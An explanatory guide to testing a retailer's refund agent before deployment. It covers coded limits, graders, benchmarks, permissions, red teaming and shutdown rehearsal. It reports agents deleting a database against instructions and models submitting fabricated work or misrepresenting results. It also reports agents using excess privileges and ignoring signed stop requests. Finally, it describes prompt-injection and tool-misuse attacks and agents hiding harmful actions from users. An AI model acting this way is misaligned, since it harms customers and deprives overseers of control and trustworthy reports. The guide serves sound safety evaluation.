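Text that an agent reads can change what it does, which makes prompt injection possible. If text typed into an ordinary web form can run as a command, programmers treat that as a bug and fix it. A language model doesn't have as firm a boundary between instructions and data, because its instructions and the customer's message both reach it as text. In the Google trial, one agent's job was to test other companies' chatbots. IMDA reports that testers gave it a malicious chatbot with harmful instructions in its replies, and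 in some runs the agent went to arbitrary web addresses. The council therefore needs a map of where outside text enters the system, like the one the retailer's engineers drew.

A supplier can change the model underneath a finished agent. Bhardwaj illustrates this with an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right team on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after the supplier updated the model without notice. Microsoft's toolkit requires exact version numbers for software packages, but that rule does not cover a model running on a supplier's servers. The council should ask whether the supplier offers a fixed model version and who would notice a change. According to IMDA, the team that built PwC Singapore's report-drafting system watches for model changes and manages the updates, so users don't have to.

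Software testers take the specification as given, but a council also has to decide whether it is acceptable. The retailer's lawyers want a clerk to confirm each refusal, and they might still want this if the agent refused refunds as accurately as the clerks do. Ordinary software can raise the same issue, as when a program automatically rejects loan applications. But programmers have to write down the rejection rule before they can code it, so somebody has usually considered whether it is acceptable. An agent with a general instruction and a broad login can act before anyone has decided whether the action is acceptable.

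### A limit in code and a limit in instructions

The retailer's payment system adds each requested refund to the earlier refunds on the order and rejects the request if the total exceeds $200. An engineer tests this by submitting a refund of $200.00 with a clerk's approval, which should go through, and then one of $200.01, which should be rejected. Testers concentrate on amounts near the limit because programmers easily write "less than" when they mean "at most". The engineer also tests a few other cases, such as an order with an earlier $150 refund and two requests that arrive at the same moment. If all these tests pass, there is little doubt that the limit works, because the payment system applies the same check to every request regardless of the model's behaviour.

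Suppose the limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions: "Never refund more than $200 on an order." The agent may refuse to refund $200.01 in the test, then pay $260 the next day to a customer who claims a manager agreed to it. It may also refund $150 twice on the same order. Nobody can list every message customers might send, so the engineer can only run many of them and count the breaches. If the agent breaks the rule once in 200 runs on average, a test of 100 runs has about a 60% chance of finding no breach. The measured breach rate also applies only to the model version and the kinds of message in the test.

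Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this second arrangement "Pretty Please" enforcement. Baracaldo blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Proper access controls could have prevented the deletion.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested how much difference it makes to enforce a company's written policy with code, using a benchmark of simulated customer service. When the policy was only in the agent's instructions, 66.3% of its attempts to change an airline record violated the policy. When a program checked each tool call before it ran, the rate fell to 2.6%. In the retail version of the benchmark, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

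The airline figure without the program depends partly on how strictly one reads the rule about asking customers for confirmation, and drops to 36.8% under a looser reading. The agent also ran on a fairly small model, and the strongest current models may well follow instructions better. The council would still have to estimate how often these models fail, and repeat the estimate whenever the model changed.

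Hard limits are best put in code, where ordinary tests apply. IMDA gives the same advice, especially for higher-risk actions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds that an attacker cannot use prompts to get an exception to a coded rule, because the rule sits outside the text that the model reads. The system it describes also blocks the agent's action if the checking software fails.

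The instruction is still worth keeping because it lets the agent explain the limit to the customer and avoid requests that the payment system will reject. In the customer-service experiments in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the agents had the written policy both with and without a program to enforce it.

Coded rules can be wrong too. When Yu and colleagues had an AI model translate written policies into rules, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools the agent needed to authenticate anyone. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules for similar structural faults. Another rule had no structural fault but blocked 95.9% of the relevant tool calls in runs where the agent had completed the task correctly.

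*ToolGuardian* (2026) states that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends testing the rules with planted faults and with scenarios that other people have written. The retailer's engineers should also test what the rules allow, because a payment system that rejected every refund would pass any test of the $200 limit.

Even a rule that works as intended can block legitimate work. In a set of simulated banking tasks, the program that Yu and colleagues built stopped every payment to the attacker's account. It also blocked payment of a genuine bill, because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill and the rule treated the bill as an untrusted source. With no attack, the agent's success rate was 79.2% without the program and 70.8% with it. There were only 16 tasks, too few to be sure of the size of the loss, but a council should expect some loss and ask the team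 to measure it.

Some rules are too vague to enforce in code, such as Baracaldo's example of a rule against sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Developers can reduce sycophancy with activation steering, which changes the model's behaviour as it runs, but no method guarantees that the model will comply. Sometimes a team can redesign the task instead. The retailer's approved email templates, for example, leave the agent no way to promise compensation. The $200 cap limits how much the agent can lose on one order but does not ensure that the customer deserved the refund, so the council still needs to test refund decisions with repeated runs on realistic cases.

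### How much software testing already covers

Software engineers have dealt with randomness and unclear requirements for years. Some of their tests are "flaky", meaning that they pass or fail unpredictably although the code has not changed. Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large projects to flaky tests. When engineers don't know the correct output, which is called the oracle problem, they can use metamorphic testing, which compares the results of related inputs. Testers have used it on compilers, databases and search engines. For the refund agent, they could change the customer's name or correct the spelling in a message and check that the decision stays the same.

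This reply is right about the methods, and agent testers should borrow them. But programmers treat a flaky test as a defect to remove, whereas some variation is normal in an agent, so someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. A council doesn't have to make that decision for a payment function, because the function is expected to add up every total correctly.

Agent tests can also be expensive to repeat, whereas ordinary unit tests cost almost nothing. Bhardwaj estimates that a team needs about 100 runs of each scenario to detect a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate. For 50 scenarios, that is 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, the team would spend $25,000 to $75,000 every time it checked a change. Simple agents are far cheaper to test. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each.

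Older methods can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Wald's sequential test, a statistical procedure that stops as soon as the evidence is clear, cut the number of runs in Bhardwaj's experiments by 78%. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) adapts techniques that programmers use to choose which regression tests to repeat after a change. The adapted techniques use task descriptions and related data to select a smaller set of tasks, without running the agent first.

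The reply does not address what the agent should be authorized to do. Metamorphic tests could show that the refund agent refuses claims consistently, but the retailer would still have to decide whether the agent may refuse them without a clerk's involvement.

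## Testing whether the agent can do its job

A council needs to know how well an agent does a job before deciding how much of that job to hand to it. In its agent framework, IMDA suggests that teams test whether the agent completes the task accurately, follows procedures and approval routes, calls its tools correctly, and copes with errors and unusual cases. IMDA describes each of these four tests in a line or two and sets no pass marks, so each team has to work out the details and pass marks for its own agent.

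### Task execution

The team gives the agent a whole job in the sandbox and then checks what changed in the systems. In one test of the refund agent, a customer writes that a $38 kettle never arrived, and the courier's record shows a delivery to the wrong street. The run passes if the payment system shows exactly one refund of $38 to the original card and the customer has an email confirming it. The team should check those records itself, because an agent can report a refund it never made.

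The main result is the share of cases the agent completes correctly, and the team should also record the time and cost per case. A single average can hide poor results on one type of case. Suppose the agent succeeds in 95% of missing-parcel cases and 60% of damaged-goods cases. If four-fifths of the test cases are missing parcels and the rest are damaged goods, the overall score is a respectable 88%, which hides the 40% failure rate on damaged goods. The retailer's council was able to exclude damaged goods only because the team reported each type of claim separately.

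### Compliance with policy

Suppose the retailer treats a parcel as lost only once it is seven days overdue. The team writes a case in which the parcel is five days late and an angry customer wants a refund today. The agent should give the customer an update but no refund. In another case, a customer has an honest claim for $120, and the agent has to send it to a clerk with the facts the clerk needs.

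When the team measures how often the agent follows each rule, it should count only the cases where the agent could break that rule. If 10 of 200 test cases involve a parcel that is less than seven days late, an agent that ignores the waiting period still complies in 95% of the cases. The team should also count attempted breaches. The payment system blocks a $120 refund that no clerk has approved, so the payment records would show no breaches even if the agent tried to skip the clerk every time.

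### Tool calls

IMDA wants to know whether an agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs. The team compares the log of each run with what the case required. For example, if a customer ordered a $38 kettle and a $45 lamp but only the lamp arrived, the team would compare the log with the steps needed to deal with the missing kettle.

| What the log should show | Example of a fault |
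|---|---|
| Right tool | The agent emails the customer a third time when it should pass the case to staff |
| Right permission | It requests the order history of a neighbour who may have taken in the parcel |
| Right inputs | It requests a refund of $83, the price of both items |
| Right order | It announces the refund before the payment system has confirmed it |

Scoring each call separately makes an agent look better than it is. If each call is right 98% of the time and a job takes ten calls, the agent completes the job without a faulty call only about 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The council should therefore see the share of runs with no faulty call. The engineers will also want the faults broken down by type so they know what to fix.

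The test can also be too strict. The agent may look up the order and the courier's record in either sequence, and a test that accepts only one would fail good runs. The team should require a specific sequence only where it matters, such as checking earlier refunds before paying.

### Errors and edge cases

The engineers test robustness by causing faults on purpose. In one case the sandbox payment system pays the $38 but returns a timeout message instead of a confirmation. An agent that tries again may pay the customer twice. A better agent checks the payment record first or hands the case to staff. The team counts separately how often the agent recovers, stops safely or does damage, because too many safe stops waste the clerks' time and a double payment loses money.

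In the trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, testers ran an agent against real chatbots, some in a staging environment. They could see whether it refreshed a session or retried a prompt when a page loaded slowly or it hit a usage limit. Their prompts varied in length, language and format. IMDA reports that the agent handled the different languages and formats well but had difficulty reproducing longer responses accurately because it relied on screenshots, a problem that tests using only short texts would probably have missed.

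Even a good robustness score covers only the faults the engineers thought of, and simulated faults tend to be tidier than real ones. The sandbox returns a clear error message, whereas a live system may return half a record. The retailer's engineers can get more realistic faults from the order system's past outages.

### Building the test suite

The best test cases come from real requests. The retailer handles 300 a day, so it has more than 100,000 customer messages from the past year, along with the clerks' decisions. The team removes the personal details and draws a random sample to estimate how the agent would do on an ordinary day. Some of the clerks' decisions were wrong, so the council asked senior refund staff to agree on the right answers.

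A random sample will contain few rare cases, and some of those have serious consequences. IMDA recommends varied datasets partly to expose unlikely behaviour with a high impact. The team therefore adds a second set by hand, with cases such as a box that arrived with the wrong item, a customer who paid partly with a gift card, or a relative writing on behalf of someone who has died. It should report the scores for the two sets separately. A combined score would not estimate everyday performance, because rare cases are far more common in the test than in the inbox.

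The senior clerks will still disagree about some cases after discussing them. These cases belong in the test because customers will keep sending similar ones. The team can accept either decision or require the agent to hand the case to a person.

IMDA wants the test environment to match the live one as closely as possible, including how its tools behave, but weighs this against the danger of giving an untested agent access to real systems. The retailer's sandbox has invented customers and a payment tool that records refunds without paying them. It also needs the flaws of the real order system, such as duplicate accounts and missing delivery scans. If each test customer has just three orders with clean records, finding the right order will be much easier in testing than after launch.

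The council's accuracy requirement also needs a baseline, which is the score clerks get on the same cases at their normal pace. If a program already does part of the job, that program is a baseline too. The kinds of error also matter, because tired clerks make scattered mistakes, while an agent that misreads one clause of the policy may make the same mistake with every customer the clause applies to.

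Finally, the release gate accepts only results from one exact configuration, so the team has to freeze the agent, including its settings, during testing. A setting can matter as much as a change of model. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2's results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. The model cost an average of $6.72 per task at the "high" effort setting. At the maximum setting, it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the cheaper setting just below. A test report that gives only the model's name therefore does not identify what the team tested.

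### When the agent should ask, escalate or refuse

Sometimes the agent does its job by not completing the task. If a customer with three open orders writes "it never came, I want my money back", the agent should ask which order. If the claim is for $450, or the customer mentions a cut from broken glass, the agent should pass the case to staff. If the customer wants the money on a different card, the agent should decline.

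These cases are easy to grade badly. When no money should move, an agent that crashed on opening the email leaves the same payment record as one that handled the request properly. The test also has to check that the agent asked the question, handed the request over or gave the explanation.

The grader has to check the agent's tool calls as well as its text. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review of 24 sources on agent evaluation and governance, cites research showing that refusal in text does not reliably carry over to tool calls. An agent might tell the customer that it cannot change the card and still send the request to the payment system.

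Each case of this kind needs a closely matching one in which the agent should go ahead. Otherwise an agent that passes everything to staff gets the highest score. Suppose 20 of 100 cases belong with staff, and the agent hands over 18 of them along with 24 of the other 80. It has handed over 90% of the cases it should, but also 30% of those it should have handled itself. Needless handovers may also make people less careful with the necessary ones. At an industry meeting on agents held in Singapore by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, speakers named the weakening of human checks over time as one of the main added risks.

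### Choosing the graders

A grader is the program, AI model or person that decides whether a test run passed. IMDA suggests different graders for different parts of a run, such as fixed programs for structured tool calls and AI models or people for the agent's reasoning. For the refund agent, the work could divide like this:

| What to grade | Grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, card, number of refunds, order of calls | Program | The records contain an exact answer |
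| Whether an email answers the customer's question | AI model, with people checking a sample | Many wordings are acceptable and there are many emails |
| Whether the agent judged a photograph of damage correctly | Senior clerk | The judgement takes experience, and the agent is weak here |
| Whether the run as a whole made sense | AI model to flag odd runs, people to read those and some others | A fault may be visible only across several steps |

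Grading programs cost little to run and return the same result every time, but they check only what somebody wrote down. Human graders can notice things nobody thought to specify. Because they are slow and sometimes disagree, two clerks should grade some of the same runs. If the team runs 400 cases five times each and a person needs five minutes per run, reading everything would take about 167 hours, which is why teams turn to AI graders.

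In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made of real freelance projects, paid human graders normally judge the work. Its developers also tried AI graders calibrated on the work of older models. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated the success rate of GPT-5.5 almost threefold and that of Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fabricated images of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

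Checking a refund email is far easier than judging a 3D model, so the retailer can expect smaller errors from an AI grader. But the result suggests that an AI grader is safer for comparing two versions of an agent than for showing that either meets a pass mark. It also suggests that the team should compare the grader's scores with people's again whenever the agent gets a new model, since the calibration on older models did not hold for newer ones.

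### What testers learned in Singapore

Companies gained experience with this kind of testing in the Global AI Assurance Pilot. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched it in February 2025 to develop common practice in testing generative AI applications, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed such applications with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports that the participants covered ten industries.

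The testers examined each finished application rather than the underlying model. One reason, according to the AI Verify Foundation, is that connecting a model to an organisation's existing data, processes and systems creates more points of failure.

EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that one lesson from the pilot was the need for human experts at every stage of testing, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Shameek Kundu of the AI Verify Foundation said the technology was not yet good enough to trust blindly. The pilot dates from early 2025 and covered generative AI applications in general, so it is more useful as a guide to organising tests than as evidence about today's agents. However, the 2026 grading results from the Remote Labor Index also suggest that human judges are needed.

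The pilot collected practitioners' experience and was not a controlled study, so it can't show how many failures the testing prevented. It led to a continuing scheme that has matched companies with testers since July 2025, according to the OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

Version 1.5 of IMDA's agent framework includes a case on TracyAI, an agent that the Singapore company Cyber Sierra built to fill in security and compliance questionnaires, which often contain hundreds of repetitive questions. The agent searches past questionnaires, security policies and a folder of evidence. The compliance team of a large financial institution in Hong Kong uses it, and IMDA reports that a job that typically took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes.

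Early in development, Cyber Sierra's agent gave inaccurate answers when its files included several versions of the same document, some out of date. It also copied from an old questionnaire that relied on expired documents. Testing in a sandbox with one current copy of each policy would have hidden both problems. Cyber Sierra solved them mostly outside the model, by organising the documents into a graph with versions and expiry dates so that fixed rules pick the current ones.

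TracyAI also checks its own drafts. An AI judge assesses whether the draft answers the question, agrees with the evidence and avoids unsupported claims, and a second check calculates scores such as faithfulness to the sources. The agent then revises the draft, and the run ends if the draft has not passed both checks within three rounds.

Such checks are useful, but testers of an agent like this need a different grader. Every answer they see has already passed the built-in judge, so grading with the same judge would give a nearly perfect score whatever the agent's real accuracy. The case study reports the time saved but gives no accuracy figure. A council considering a similar agent would want to know how many answers the compliance staff had to correct and how long they spent checking.

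### Why a public benchmark score is not enough

Local tests like these take weeks, while a vendor can usually offer public benchmark scores straight away. IMDA accepts a public benchmark in place of a new test if it is well designed and represents the organisation's situation. For most agents, such a benchmark will be hard to find.

Public benchmarks cover only a small share of the tasks people do at work. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, which makes benchmarks itself, matches 29 of them to a list of 18,797 tasks that American workers do. These benchmarks cover 924 of the tasks, about 5%. Overall rankings also hide differences between kinds of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the research group Epoch AI's general capability index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software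 engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, so a company choosing a coding agent by the general index would have picked the model that scored lower at coding.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real work than most benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元. The agent gets the client's brief and input files and must deliver finished work. Human judges compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

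When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or missing files. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, so a council that rejected an agent last year for lack of ability should test again before relying on the old result.

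But the retailer can't use the 41.3% score to decide whether to approve its refund agent. The projects produce files such as a video or a floor plan, while the refund agent makes payments and must follow a policy and stay within limits on its authority. The score is also an average over very different fields, so an agent might do much better or worse in any one of them.

Part of the gain also came from changes to the setup around the model. In the July tests, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models in that round had $50. An organisation that runs the same model with a simple scaffold and a small budget should not expect the published score.

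Vendors' comparisons can have the same problem. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, but Franzen notes that Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one. A buyer can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the models rather than the effort settings.

Some benchmarks also have design faults. Koch and Wellbrock cite a study in which small design choices misstated agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent able to do 30% of the tasks could appear to do 60%. In October 2026 Epoch AI published verdicts rating one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four others provided too little information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common the faults are, but a council can reasonably ask whether anyone independent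 has examined the benchmark cited in a vendor's brochure.

Epoch also ran a local test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the organisation's daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

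In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who gave points for a clear report and finding might well have passed it. A council should ask how many whole tasks the agent completed to an acceptable standard, because an agent can meet most of the criteria and still produce work that someone has to redo.

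A month later Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index. In the local tests, Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the evaluation, and Epoch now partly automates it.

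## Testing security, permissions and shutdown

An agent can match the clerks on every past case and still be unsafe to deploy. The refund agent's test cases came from ordinary customers, few of whom were trying to take control of the agent. The council also needs evidence that outsiders cannot easily redirect the agent, that it cannot exceed its permissions, and that people can stop it.

### The permission review

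The security team starts by listing every tool and marking which of the four capabilities in Dynamo AI's review it provides. The retailer already knows that its agent has all four, but the list shows which tools they come from.

| Tool | Reads private data | Takes in untrusted content | Communicates outside | Changes records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's message | Yes | Yes | No | No |
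| Look up the order | Yes | Yes, delivery notes | No | No |
| Check the courier's record | Yes | Yes | Yes, tracking number only | No |
| Email the customer | No | No | Yes | No |
| Request a refund | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pass the case to staff | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of these marks are easy to miss. Customers typed the delivery notes stored in the order system, but engineers may treat that system as trusted because the retailer owns it. The courier lookup sends data to another company, although an attacker can leak little data through it if it accepts only a tracking number.

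The team then looks for risky combinations of capabilities. Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who controls something such an agent reads may be able to make it send out the private data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, can access sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

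The refund agent needs security, permissions and shutdown tests. Nobody approves its refunds below $50, so the council has to decide whether the payment system's checks are reliable enough to replace human approval. These checks keep an attacker from redirecting the money but cannot catch every false claim.

Often the job requires one of the properties, so the team has to remove another. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a coding agent that reviews changes submitted by strangers. It has to read untrusted text, so the engineers can hide all passwords and keys from it or cut off its network access. Meta also allows an agent to change properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

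Meta warns that its rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent can therefore pass the combination check and still have far more access than its job needs. Meta also notes that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

### What the agent can reach and what it uses

An agent's login can permit far more than its trajectories show it using. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed.

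Unused access matters because an attacker who takes over the agent can use all of it. If the refund agent's login could open staff payroll files, those files would be at risk even if the agent had behaved correctly in a thousand runs. The usual remedy is least privilege: giving the agent only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this at several levels: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, what the agent may enter into it, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives.

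Trimming permissions can remove some that the agent needs, since a permission missing from the trajectories may be needed only at certain times of year, such as Christmas. The same paper recommends counting wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

The trajectories can also reveal an agent that uses more access than it needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the final answer is correct. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all do the job, three of them with higher privileges than necessary. Six of the models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst, the small open model Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%,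 while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%.

Tool failures made this worse. The researchers simulated temporary faults, such as connection errors, in the lower-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Instructions to prefer lower-privilege tools gave only limited protection once tools began to fail. Newer models may behave better, but the retailer's engineers can easily check which tool the agent tries after a failure, because they already simulate payment timeouts.

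### Testing against attack

In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker so that the organisation can find weaknesses before a real attacker does. For an agent like the retailer's, the council can ask for four kinds of test:

| Test | Purpose | Set-up | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Find out whether outside text can change what the agent does | Testers put instructions in material the agent reads during an ordinary task | Share of attempts that cause the forbidden action, and share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes |
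| Data leaks | Find out whether private data can get out by any route | Invented customers have unique details, and testers pose as other customers | Number of those details that appear in emails, web requests or another customer's case |
| Tool misuse | Find out whether someone can get the agent to use a permitted tool for a forbidden purpose | Testers mix an improper request with a proper one | Forbidden calls attempted and forbidden calls completed, counted separately |
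| Corrupted memory | Find out whether false information from one session affects later ones | Testers add a false entry, then run ordinary cases in new sessions | Share of later cases affected, and the time staff need to find and delete the entry |

IMDA lists memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise among the common threats to agents. An agent that keeps nothing between sessions does not need the memory test.

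The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) illustrates tool misuse with an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, although the insider has no right to delete the logs. A test that used only authorized staff would not have found this problem.

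As in the competence tests, the grader has to check the sandbox's records as well as the reply. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on red-teaming services for agents, points out that an attack's real effects may not appear in the reply. The team should also run the attacks with the protective software switched off in the sandbox. If the agent then follows 1 injected instruction in 20, the council knows how much security depends on the email and payment tools blocking bad requests.

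Suppliers' security figures need careful reading because results vary greatly with how an attack reaches the agent. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the attacker types into the chat. When malicious instructions were hidden in content that an agent processed, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a council reviewing an agent that reads email needs the figure for hidden instructions.

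### A public competition to attack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a red-teaming competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes from the UK and the US. The competition had a $40,000 prize pool, and its 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models.

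The organisers designed 41 scenarios in which an agent used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In each, the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether its final reply hid this from the user. Hiding it matters because a user who sees a normal reply has no reason to look at the log.

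The participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with business tools (4.82%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%).

Despite a low success rate per attempt, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn, not as a forecast of real incidents.

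The models in that round are now old. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models resist human attackers better, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that a more capable automated attacker could still reliably trick models that earlier tests had rated robust. Although 6,000 attempts failed in another test, Willison (2026) still advised against any deployment in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

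This supports the retailer's approach of limiting what a misled agent can do. Red-team results still help to compare models and find weak tools, but the council should be wary of an approval that depends on the agent never following an injected instruction.

### What six security agencies ask for

The guidance with the firewall example comes from six government agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six, announced it on May 1, 2026. The agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and they divide the advice among those who develop, supply and operate agents. Before deployment, they recommend that organisations:

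- model realistic threats, using current lists of the ways attackers target agents;
- test the agent in a sandbox and carry out red teaming, including attacks on several agents together;
- evaluate it at different levels of autonomy and with different tools, models and access;
- verify that outside components come from trusted sources and are up to date;
- set the system to stop and refer uncertain cases to people;
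- develop and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from a takeover of the agent;
- build in a way to return to an earlier version that behaved well.

The organisation should then deploy in phases, giving the agent more access and autonomy only as evaluations support it. System designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and the agent should have no say in this.

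The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this would rule out the refund agent, which handles names, addresses and money. But in the same document the agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. A council can reasonably treat the restriction as the default and require a written reason for any exception. For the refund agent, the retailer could cite its payment caps and the small share of requests the agent handles.

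The guidance sets no pass marks. The agencies acknowledge that existing security evaluations may be sensitive to small changes in wording and may only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. A council following this advice would give a rehearsed shutdown at least as much weight as a good red-team score.

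### Rehearsing a shutdown

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. It advises developers to build those controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that they work regardless of what the model generates.

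Experiments support this advice. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and checked whether the model stopped. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, with six versions of the request at ten points in each recording. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on a set of bug fixes, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Some models confirmed the signature but carried on anyway, often to finish the work. In the bug-fixing and command-line tests, most failures were proposals for more work without an explicit refusal, so an alarm triggered only by explicit refusals would have missed them.

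Without the signature check, the failure rate of Claude Fable 5 on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. But obeying every request to stop is also a weakness, because an outsider could hide such a request in a file to shut down a company's agent. When the researchers hid stop requests in files the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Claude Fable 5 in one.

The council should therefore ask for a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) also recommends. At the retailer, the scaffolding can stop sending requests to the model, and the payment system can reject the agent's login. The team then rehearses three operations.

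Staff pause the agent partway through a task, such as after it has paid a refund but before it has emailed the customer. They check that no further tool call goes through and that a clerk can see what remains to be done.

**Revoking access.** Engineers cancel the agent's login during a run, then try every tool with the old credentials and record how long it takes until the last tool rejects them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a system that checks permissions only at start-up can keep acting on an outdated approval.

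**Undoing actions.** *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as returning to a saved checkpoint and taking a compensating action for each effect that has already happened. The retailer can restore a case file from a backup, but it has to recover a wrong refund from the customer and send a correction after a wrong email. The team records how many of the effects it reversed, how long this took and what it cost. If another company hosts the agent, the contract should specify who does this work.

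The rehearsal should measure how long it takes to stop the agent, as well as whether the shutdown succeeds. This time runs from the first faulty action to the last. The team also records separately how long staff took to notice the problem, how long they took to reach someone with authority to stop the agent, and how long the command took to work. It should hold at least one rehearsal at a weekend, when the first two steps are likely to be slower.

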